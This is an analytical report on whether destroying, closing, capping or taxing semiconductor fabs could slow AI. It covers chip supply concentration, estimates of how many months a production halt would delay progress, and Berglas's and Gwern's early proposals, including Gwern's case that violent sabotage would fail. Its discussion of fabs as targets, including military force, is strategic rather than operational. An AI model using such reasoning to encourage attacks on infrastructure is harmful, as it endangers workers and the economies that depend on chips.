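# Destroying or taxing semiconductor factories to slow AI development: feasibility and tradeoffs

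## How AI development depends on a few chip factories

Training and running an advanced AI model takes very large numbers of specialised chips. One Taiwanese company makes most of the processors, three companies make the memory that goes with them, and a single Dutch company sells the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Since at least 2012, people who worry about the pace of AI have asked whether a government could slow it by destroying chip factories, closing them, capping their output or taxing what they make. The idea has since come up in war plans, export controls, treaty proposals and tax proposals.

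### From a design to a data centre

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin polished discs about 30 centimetres across. A chip consists mainly of transistors, tiny electrical switches, and a large AI processor has tens of billions of them or more. To build them, machines coat the wafer with a thin film, project a pattern onto it with light, and etch away part of the film along the pattern. They repeat these steps layer by layer for months. The work happens in clean rooms, where the air must contain a thousand times fewer particles than the air in a hospital operating room, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's 2023 survey *Semiconductors*. Toews (2023) notes in *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI* that one speck of dust can ruin a production run worth millions of dollars.

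Lithography is the chipmaking step that uses light. For the smallest features, fabs need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. Each generation of manufacturing process, or node, has a name such as "3-nanometre" or "N3", which no longer refers to any particular measurement. A leading-edge chip is made with the most advanced process in volume production, which at the end of 2026 is the 2-nanometre class. AI chips often use a process a step or two older. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for example, use a 4-nanometre-class process.

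Firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI accelerators, which are chips for training or running AI models. Most of these firms are "fabless", meaning they own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is by far the biggest foundry. A foundry prints many copies of a design on each wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies.

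A processor die needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so an AI accelerator also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. A "base die" at the bottom of each stack links the memory to the processor. Samsung makes the base die for HBM4, its current generation, on its own 4-nanometre process (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). TSMC also makes base dies on its 3-nanometre lines, so the memory depends partly on the factories that make the processors.

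Chips are joined together in a separate specialty called advanced packaging. TSMC's main method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), mounts processor dies and memory stacks close together on one base. The finished package goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server, and the server into a data centre, whose owner uses the computing power (compute) or rents it out. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company checks on the buildings and racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips will not end up in storage.

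### Who makes the chips

The shares in the table come from two Counterpoint Research trackers, *Q3 2026 Highlights* for foundries and *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* for memory. The packaging figure is a capacity target that Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market researcher IDC, reported in March.

| Product | Makers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract chips of all kinds | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China), UMC (Taiwan), GlobalFoundries (United States) | 75%, 6%, 5%, 4% and 3% of revenue, third quarter |
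| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix (South Korea), Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, second quarter |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan) is the main supplier | Target of 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Only maker |

The foundry row understates how concentrated AI chip production is, because it counts cheap chips for cars and appliances along with the most advanced ones. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review put Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced chip production at over 90% in 2023. In the memory row, it is uncertain which company leads. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue to SK hynix's $7.6 billion, though 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, notes that the bank based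 this on export statistics. Whichever company leads, South Korean firms sell about five-sixths of the world's HBM.

All of these products are scarce. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited the growth of TSMC's customers. On the January call, according to the summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, TSMC's managers named wafer supply, ahead of electricity, as the main limit on AI. TSMC sells wafers, so its view may be biased, but an analyst on the April call reported hearing the same from TSMC's customers. Memory makers cannot easily end their own shortage because they make HBM on the same production lines as the ordinary memory in servers and PCs (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*). Counterpoint expects most of the big new memory fabs to start up only in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*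 (2026).

### How far production has moved out of Taiwan

The largest attempt to spread production is TSMC's site in Arizona. The plan has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, and the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 leading-edge fabs and packaging plants in it. Only the first fab makes chips so far. It has run a 4-nanometre-class process at high volume since late 2024, which is recent enough for many AI accelerators. TSMC finished the second fab's building in 2025 and planned to move equipment in during the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. That fab should make 3-nanometre chips in volume from the third quarter of 2027, a little ahead of the earlier plan, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a report on TSMC's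 October call. TSMC aims to make 2-nanometre chips at the third by the end of the decade. It broke ground on a fifth on December 4, 2026, but gave no production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

Arizona gets each new process four to five years after Taiwan, where TSMC began volume production of 3-nanometre chips at the end of 2022 and of 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei explained that the company starts each new node in Taiwan as a matter of policy, because production engineers have to work closely with the research staff there. TSMC also expects Arizona to produce far less, with tens of thousands of wafers a month compared with a target of 165,000 a month for 3-nanometre wafers alone, nearly all of which come from Taiwan for now. Over the next several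 years, it plans to build 13 more fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

Packaging in Arizona is further behind. TSMC began work on its first packaging plant there in 2026 and wants it running before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Until it opens, Arizona dies that need TSMC's packaging have to leave the state.

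Samsung and Intel have narrowed the technical gap with TSMC. Both had 2-nanometre-class products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's customers did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those products were Samsung's own phone processor and Intel's own laptop processor. Samsung has lost ground in the market for outside customers. Its share of foundry revenue fell from 8% to 6.4% between the second quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while TSMC's rose from 71% to 75%. Counterpoint Research attributes Samsung's trouble to yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The world therefore depends on Taiwan for AI accelerators nearly as much as it did in 2023, with one American fab as a partial exception and more to come around 2030.

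### Why there are so few

Cost is the obvious reason so few of these factories exist. Toews reports that TSMC spent $20 billion on a single fab in Taiwan. Its Arizona plan averages about $22 billion per facility, including packaging plants. Rock's law, an old rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a new fab doubles about every four years. The two TSMC figures suggest a slower rise lately, though they compare different kinds of plant in different countries. TSMC's total spending has certainly jumped. Its capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, compared with $101 billion for the previous three years combined.

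Only a company that sells enormous numbers of chips can sustain such costs, however wealthy its backers. GlobalFoundries set out to match TSMC with backing from an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund worth about $300 billion. In 2018, after nine years and billions of dollars, it gave up on making leading-edge chips because it was too small for the yearly investment to ever pay off.

A chipmaker can buy equipment more easily than it can shorten the schedule. Wei says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, so full output comes three to five years after the decision to build. If the process is new as well, development, construction and ramp-up together take five to seven years. The second Arizona fab had its walls and roof up in 2025, but volume production starts about two years after the building is finished. In that time engineers install the machines, get the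 line to produce working chips consistently, and help each customer test its designs on it.

Much of that work is learning by doing. A fab improves a process by running it, finding out what spoils chips, and correcting hundreds of small settings. When Samsung began 3-nanometre production in 2022, its yield was between 10% and 20%, according to estimates Toews cites, while TSMC's reached as much as 80%. At those rates, Samsung needed four to eight times as many wafers to make the same number of good chips. Both companies could buy the same lithography machines, so the difference must have come largely from what their engineers knew and how they worked together. Some of this knowledge is written down, but much of it exists only in teams, which would explain why TSMC keeps its newest process near its researchers and why Wei said in April that experience in Arizona had made him more confident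 of building there.

Chip designers are also slow to switch foundries. They have to fit their product to the new foundry's process, make test chips and wait for capacity, which Wei said takes about five years in all.

For the same reasons, replacing lost fabs would take years, even for a competitor with unlimited funds and immediate delivery of the machines.

### Fabs and laboratories as places to act

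A leading-edge fab is also very hard to hide. TSMC says its Arizona campus covers more than 1,100 acres (about 4.5 square kilometres) and expects the first three fabs to employ 6,000 people, in addition to tens of thousands in construction and supply. Fabs use so much water that the campus is getting its own reclamation plant, and so much electricity that in Taiwan the company plans its supply with the state utility and the government. TSMC has named Applied Materials, ASM, ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron as makers of the tools inside its Arizona facility. Anyone building a secret leading-edge fab would have to buy from several firms like these, and would need EUV machines from ASML, which knows who its customers are.

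An AI laboratory is much easier to move than a chip factory. It consists of hundreds or thousands of people, their code, the weights of their models (the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine what it does) and a great many computers, often rented. According to Toews, cloud companies owned most of the world's AI chips in 2023 and rented them out. The people can change employers or countries. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. A government that closed a laboratory could find the same staff working elsewhere within months, on computers that had never stopped running. Data centres are large and conspicuous, but there are far more of them than leading-edge fabs, and they are spread across many more countries.

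Some people look to the factories because fabs, unlike AI laboratories, are few, visible and slow to replace. Yet acting against a fab would affect only the supply of new chips, and the accelerators already in use would keep working. Fabs also make chips for much besides AI. 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that smartphones brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators and other processors, brought in 68%. Whether concentration makes fabs the better place to act therefore depends on how much AI would slow without new chips, how long the shortage would last, and how much else would go short in the meantime.

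## How much AI would slow if new chips stopped arriving

If every fab that makes AI accelerators closed tomorrow, the slowdown in AI progress would depend on how fast the number of accelerators in use had been growing and how much of AI's progress comes from that growth. The rest of the progress comes from better algorithms, which don't require new factories.

### The size and age of the stock

The best public figures come from *AI Chip Sales*, a database that the nonprofit research group Epoch AI compiles from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Its unit is the H100 equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's newer TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100e. The estimates are rough, and the high end of most ranges is about twice the low end.

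By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Data centres need time to install what they buy, so probably only 12 to 16 million were running. The same delay would reduce the initial effect of any halt, because chips already sold would keep coming into use for another three to six months.

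The stock tripled in 2025 and has grown a little more slowly since. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), calculates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales grow steadily for long enough, the stock will grow at the same rate. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), similarly finds that computing capacity grew 2.6 times over the latest year. An older estimate by Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, is higher, at 3.3 times a year, because it includes the surge of 2023. At 2.5 times a year, total sales would reach about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026. That is plausible given recent deliveries, which included 2 million H100e of Google's processors in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

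The computing power of the stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold each year, so 60% of it is in chips less than a year old and 84% is in chips less than two years old. If deliveries stopped, the stock would therefore shrink slowly at first. The exact rate is uncertain because it depends on how long chips last, which Epoch AI puts at several years while noting that the exact figure is controversial. If chips last five years, a two-year halt would outlast only the chips that were already three years old when it began, which hold about 6% of the computing power. After four years without deliveries, 40% would be gone.

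### What a two-year halt would cost

Researchers define effective compute as the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a developer can train a model of a given ability with a third of the compute needed a year earlier.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the main estimates of this rate. The best known is a factor of 3 per year for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. A 2026 estimate for the whole training process is a factor of 10 per year, and the lowest listed for the largest models is 2.5. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives an estimate of 3.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37. This rate is much less certain than the number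 of chips.

Take 2.5 for the stock and 3 for algorithms. Effective compute then grows 7.5 times a year. Because growth multiplies, it is easiest to compare in doublings:

- More chips give 1.32 doublings a year.
- Better algorithms give 1.58 doublings a year.
- Together they give 2.91 doublings a year.

Without new chips, AI developers would get only the 1.58 doublings a year that come from algorithms, which is 55% of the former pace. Over two years, they would get 3.2 doublings instead of 5.8. The missing 2.6 doublings would take about 11 months at the old pace, so a two-year halt would delay progress by about that long. If a shortage of chips for experiments also halved the pace of algorithmic improvement, the delay would be about 17 months.

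The table shows how the result changes with other growth rates. The last row uses Li's figure for the capacity to run AI agents (agentic inference capacity), which grew 4.6 times in a year because newer chips have better memory and faster links as well as more raw computing power. This measure is reasonable if the main concern is how many AI agents the world can run.

| Growth of chips, per year | Improvement of algorithms, per year | Months lost in a two-year halt, algorithms at full pace | Months lost, algorithms at half pace |
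|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 11 | 17 |
| 3.3 times | 3 times | 12 | 18 |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 12 | 18 |
| 2.5 times | 10 times | 7 | 15 |
| 4.6 times | 3 times | 14 | 19 |

Losing part of the supply of new AI chips would delay AI much less than the size of the loss suggests. If the world lost nine-tenths of its new AI chips for two years, and the remaining tenth kept growing at the old rate, the delay would be a little over 8 months, compared with 11 for a complete halt. If it lost half, the delay would be about 3 months. Even a permanent loss of half the output could never delay AI by much more than 4 months, because the stock of chips would end up at half the size it would otherwise have reached, which is one doubling behind. To slow AI a great deal this way, someone would have to stop nearly all production and keep it stopped. Lost fabs take years to replace, so a halt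 of two years or more is possible.

### How far algorithms depend on chips

The difference between 11 and 17 months comes entirely from what happens to algorithms, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the hardware and the number of calculations used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total calculations equal to what it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A halt in chip production would be far milder than either cap, since the large laboratories would still have hundreds of thousands of chips or more. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly argues that researchers could keep improving models even if the world's total compute froze, and cites DeepSeek-V3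 as an example of strong results on limited hardware. However, among the innovations that did use significant resources, Barnett found that the requirement doubled every year.

A method invented with little compute may need much more compute to yield much benefit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements, and the improvements they tested raised efficiency by less than 10 times in total. Most of the remaining gain seems to appear only in large models. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, in small training runs and 29 times as efficient in somewhat larger ones. By their extrapolation, the switch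 to the Transformer and a later change in the balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured in logarithms.

If that pattern holds, part of what people call algorithmic progress comes from using more compute and would fade during a halt. But the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the conclusion depends on extrapolating a long way. The evidence also covers only pretraining up to 2023, and much recent progress has come from later stages of training.

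Whitfill and colleagues put the dependence into an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms, E is the compute available for experiments, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra compute helps. While E grows, it offsets the growing difficulty. If E stops growing, progress continues but slows each year. With β set at 1 for illustration, and efficiency tripling each year at the start, algorithmic progress would fall to half its old pace after 11 months and to about a third after two years. A halt would then set AI back 17 months over the two years, the same as if algorithmic progress had run at half its old pace throughout.

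The equation leaves out researchers, who might partly make up for missing compute by choosing their experiments better. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive. The half-pace column is therefore a reasonable central guess for a two-year halt, but nobody has measured how much progress would slow.

### Moving the chips that already exist

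The leading laboratories could take chips from other users, but the calculation so far assumes that their share of the world's chips is fixed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller AI companies, cloud customers, and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

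OpenAI's computing power has lately grown about fourfold a year. If the two leading laboratories held 20% of the world's computing power when new chips stopped arriving, and kept growing at that rate by outbidding everyone else, they would have half of it after 8 months and all of it after 14. In practice they would never get all of it, and rental prices would rise steeply as they expanded. But for the first several months a halt might barely slow the richest laboratories, while smaller companies and universities lost access to computing power.

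A laboratory could also move chips from serving users to research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Moving everything to research would double its research compute, the same proportional gain as about nine months of growth in the world's stock, but would end its income from those users. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) compares the demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, with the capacity to produce them, and finds that demand is already outrunning supply. During a halt, each chip moved to research would therefore cost more in lost sales.

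Companies could also shift computing power within research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for the final training of models it released, and the other 90% for experiments and other training. The largest known training run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took about 940 septillion calculations, according to Our World in Data (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100 chips. If each ran at a third of its top speed of about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, they could do the same amount of work in about ten days. A company could train much larger models on its existing chips by training for longer, although this would leave fewer chips for experiments.

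Each of these moves can be made only once. They would delay the effects of a halt by months, perhaps by a year for the richest companies. After that, the fixed stock of chips would limit everyone.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, which could keep progress going without new chips. Cunningham and colleagues studied when this process would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI would speed up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. A complete halt in chip production would come close to testing whether AI had reached that point.

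In the simplest version of their model, algorithmic efficiency affects further progress in two ways. Existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms make AI systems more capable, which helps them find improvements. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The condition is:

(effect of efficiency on new improvements) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new improvements) > 1

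If the total is below 1, growth slows when the outside inputs stop growing. If it is above 1, growth speeds up anyway.

They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, to estimate whether the loop already sustains itself. They calculate that it does if a one-point rise in the score makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%, based on how much help AI engineers report getting from AI. At 9%, progress would slow during a halt, though less than it would without AI's help.

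They add that the figure has been rising lately, so it could pass 15%. If it does, a halt in new chips would delay AI but would not stop its progress from accelerating. A shortage of chips might still limit that acceleration, because AI systems that do research run on chips and need more of them for experiments. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that as AI improves, extra compute buys both more AI researchers and more experiments. On that view, new chips become more valuable to research as AI takes over more of it, and losing them would slow AI more than the simple calculation suggests.

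### Models of a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues made the most direct attempt to forecast how slower compute growth would affect AI progress. They measured progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew at a steady rate over that period. Whitfill and colleagues combined these two facts with the equation for ideas and found that the growth rate of time horizons should be proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizons.

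They checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute at nearly the same rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. They caution that two families are not enough to be decisive and that the gains seemed to level off slightly among the largest models.

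They then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In that scenario, AI agents that complete month-long tasks 50% of the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that complete them 80% of the time are delayed by seven years. These delays are much longer than those in the table above because the slowdown is permanent and algorithmic progress slows along with compute.

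When Whitfill and colleagues added growth in research staff to the model, halving compute growth slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth completely would eventually slow time-horizon growth by about 90%, so a two-year halt could delay progress by nearly 22 months. This is best read as an upper limit, because it leaves out the period in which algorithms keep improving on existing compute and because the model assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research enough to overcome the compute constraint.

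The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled restrictions on how laboratories use the chips they already have. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that if companies could use at most 15% of their compute to make models more capable, starting in January 2027, an "intelligence explosion" would be delayed by about a year. The typical company in their example now uses 64% this way, so the cap would immediately cut that compute by about three-quarters. If chip deliveries stopped instead, it would take 19 months for the total stock of chips to be that far below what it would otherwise have been.

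Slowing one company causes a far smaller delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. By the worked example above, a six-week worldwide stop in chip deliveries would cause a delay of about 19 days.

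The figure of 2 to 3 days is a poor guide to what a loss of fabs would do. Anthropic's delay has so little effect because the company continues its other research and keeps its chips. When the training run starts, it can use whatever the researchers have learned by then, and perhaps more hardware. Other companies carry on as before, and Amodei wrote that the leading American ones are rarely more than a few months apart. If chips stopped arriving everywhere, no competitor could pull ahead with new hardware, and no company could choose to end the shortage.

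### Why a later halt buys less time

In the simple calculation, a two-year halt in new chips sets AI progress back by 11 months whether it starts now or in 2030. But people who want to slow AI usually want to delay a particular capability, and an early halt delays it longer.

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 100 times as much effective compute as developers have today. If effective compute keeps growing 7.5-fold a year, they would reach it in about 2.3 years. If chip production stopped today and never resumed, but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would reach it in 4.2 years, a delay of 23 months. The delay would be 13 months if production stopped a year from now, and 3 months if it stopped two years from now, because algorithms alone would soon provide the small remaining increase.

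A halt would do even less to limit abilities that AI already has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. With algorithms improving threefold each year, it would take only about 1,000 two years later. Because the world's stock of chips is also growing, the number of such models it could train at once rises about 7.5 times a year. If a government closed the fabs late, many owners would already hold a large stock of chips, and each would need fewer and fewer of them to train the same model.

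The growth of the stock may also slow for lack of money. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, close to 1% of the world's output, and doubts that it can keep rising so fast unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year while algorithms still improved 3-fold, a two-year halt would delay AI progress by about 6 months instead of 11.

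## Gwern's 2012 case for controlling chip factories to delay AI

Proposals to slow AI by restricting hardware predate large language models. Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist, proposed a ban on faster computers in 2008, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern made a case for controlling chip factories in 2012. Both were writing about ordinary computer processors and AI that did not yet exist.

### Berglas's ban on faster computers

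Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, feared that a computer able to program as well as a person would rewrite itself, grow cleverer with each version, and soon have no use for humans. He saw no way to stop the research, because once the field came close, a small team of programmers anywhere in the world could complete it. Making chips, by contrast, takes huge investments, many kinds of specialist and extremely precise machinery, so he proposed making it illegal to build faster ones. He cited nuclear fuel as a precedent, because a bomb is fairly easy to make for anyone who has plutonium, but plutonium is very hard to make and governments control it.

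Berglas also recognised that existing processors were a problem. He reasoned that understanding speech takes up more than a ten-thousandth of the human brain, and that a desktop computer could do it almost as well as a person. A machine 10,000 times as fast as a desktop should then be at least as powerful as a brain, and he thought engineers could build one with specialised hardware in the very near future. So he wanted governments to make new processors weaker and destroy the existing ones. He thought a 1990 desktop was good enough for nearly everything people did with computers, apart from games with elaborate graphics. By his crude measure, a single Nvidia H100 is now as powerful as dozens of brains, and the world has the equivalent of tens of millions of H100s.

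Berglas hoped his ban would delay AI by a few decades or even centuries. According to a footnote in Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), he later told two researchers that he no longer believed anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

### A plan to hold back brain emulation

Gwern came across Berglas's paper only after writing the essay, and had a different aim, which was to ask what would happen to AI if the price of computing fell more slowly. Gwern uses "Moore's law" as shorthand for the steady fall in that price, though the term originally refers to the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

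Gwern saw two routes to machines smarter than people. One was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. The other was AI designed from scratch. Emulation looked like fairly straightforward engineering, but it needed between 10^18 and 10^43 operations a second, depending on how much of the brain's detail the simulation had to copy. AI from scratch might need far less computing power if researchers found efficient algorithms. Slower hardware progress would therefore make AI from scratch more likely to come first. Slower software progress would favour emulation, and slowing both might only delay the two routes.

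Slowing hardware progress was thus a proposal for people who feared emulations more than other AI, and Gwern barely argued for that fear. When a reader complained about this in a 2013 Hacker News thread on *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern quoted a paper's argument that owners could copy emulations freely and run them fast, so emulations might soon outnumber people and push most wages below what a person needs to live on. But Gwern added that emulation took up about 100 of the essay's 7,900 words and only explained how Gwern became interested in the topic. An Intel investor wondering what might go wrong could have written nearly the same piece.

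Gwern acknowledged that more expensive processors would hurt makers of cheap devices, buyers in poor countries, and the many businesses that had planned on computing getting cheaper for another decade or more. "Poverty kills, and any delay in economic growth also kills," Gwern wrote. Justifying that harm would take a very solid argument, which Gwern declined to supply. Gwern instead assumed that somebody had made the argument and spent the rest of the essay on whether the policy could work.

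### Why the factories would stay few

Gwern argued that Moore's law holding for about 60 years didn't show it was unstoppable, because nobody had ever tried to stop it. Governments had subsidised chip research throughout, and the main chipmaking countries had been unusually free of major wars. Rulers have sometimes deliberately made a technology decline, as when China abandoned its great sea expeditions in the fifteenth century and Japan suppressed firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns. A commenter objected that historians dispute how far Japan went, and that the country was doing almost no scientific research at the time. The lack of research weakens the example, since a government that slowed chips would presumably want the rest of science to continue.

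A government could slow progress in chips by stopping research, in which case manufacturers would make small improvements with existing methods and then stall. If it controlled the chip factories instead, researchers would still make discoveries, but these would have little practical effect, because a chip that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to design is profitable only if a factory makes it in huge numbers.

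Gwern preferred the fabs because there were so few of them. He compared the industry to a bow tie, with many skills and materials going into a small number of factories and countless products coming out. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at the old 130-nanometre node, but only five could at the 20- to 22-nanometre nodes, then the newest. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and TSMC was spending more than $9 billion on one in 2012. Gwern thought the price might pass $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s.

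Pressure on large fabs might drive the industry into many small ones, but Gwern argued that this shift would itself raise prices and slow progress, which was the aim. He reasoned that large fabs have an overwhelming advantage because a factory's production gets better and cheaper the more it makes.

Secret production would run into the same difficulty. Illegal drug laboratories flourish because their methods are simple and often a century old, and counterfeit electronics mostly come from legitimate factories, but nobody makes leading-edge chips in clandestine factories. The US National Security Agency had its own small fab, but around 2000 it made about 1,000 wafers a month of mostly outdated chips. Gwern also cites a 2003 paper by Senator Joseph Lieberman, who argued that even the Pentagon could not keep its own fab at the leading edge for more than a generation or two if the best research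 and manufacturing moved to China.

### States and small groups

Gwern concluded that a state or coalition of states could control how fast computing advances. It could withhold research subsidies, regulate fabs, fine their owners or, at the extreme, use military force. States have more or less functional decision-making processes and diplomatic influence, and powerful states favor the status quo.

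A small violent group has none of this, and Gwern argued that it would fail and damage its own cause. Terrorist groups have achieved their stated aims only a few per cent of the time. They change their demands, refuse compromises and provoke a backlash. Gwern argued that people join them mainly for companionship, so the groups have little reason to choose methods that work.

A group worried about AI would also struggle to inspire much devotion. Its reasoning would be too abstract, and its leaders would have nothing to promise, since the only visible result of success would be that chips stayed as they were. Violent environmentalists had a far better-documented grievance and lived among people who broadly shared their concern, yet they managed little beyond petty arson and vandalism. Cooperating governments have also broken up international networks, and the chip industry would rebuild elsewhere.

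A more general reason to distrust anyone drawn to such a plan is that everyone's estimate of how dangerous AI is will be wrong to some degree. The people who turn to violence will tend to be those with the highest estimates, and therefore the largest errors. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles an auction, where the winner has often overestimated what the prize is worth. Requiring many people to approve a decision reduces the problem, because their errors partly cancel out.

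Some early readers nevertheless read the essay as a defence of sabotage. Gwern changed the title and rewrote the summary to rule out terrorism from the start.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Gwern's main evidence that states can hold back a technology is the record on nuclear weapons. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have them by 1964. By Gwern's count only eight had them in 2012, and several others had given up their weapons or their programmes. The newcomers' bombs were also crude by American and Russian standards. Gwern concluded that the most advanced version of a technology is much easier to suppress than a decades-old version.

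Slowing Moore's law would also be a modest goal by comparison, since it only means ending exponential growth. Nuclear weapons would have their own Moore's law if North Korea passed the bomb to one more country within 18 months, two more in the next 18 months, and then four, or if it kept doubling the size or number of its bombs, but nobody expects it to do either.

One commenter granted that restricting chips might be physically easier than restricting nuclear weapons but thought it would be much harder politically. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 put no limits on the arsenals of the five countries that already had nuclear weapons. Those five gained from keeping other countries from getting them, and they had the power to enforce the ban. Many of the countries best placed to build a bomb already had American protection. A limit on chips would burden every country that signed it, as a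 limit on carbon emissions does, and any country that refused would gain an advantage.

Gwern answered that experts had also expected nuclear non-proliferation to fail, and that advancing the state of the art in chips is harder than building a bomb. Gwern also argued that chips are small and easy to trade, so the country that makes them keeps little of the benefit, and that a country cut off from foreign suppliers would need decades to catch up. These replies mostly concern how hard it is to cheat. They do not explain why the chipmaking countries would agree, and on that question the commenter's argument was stronger.

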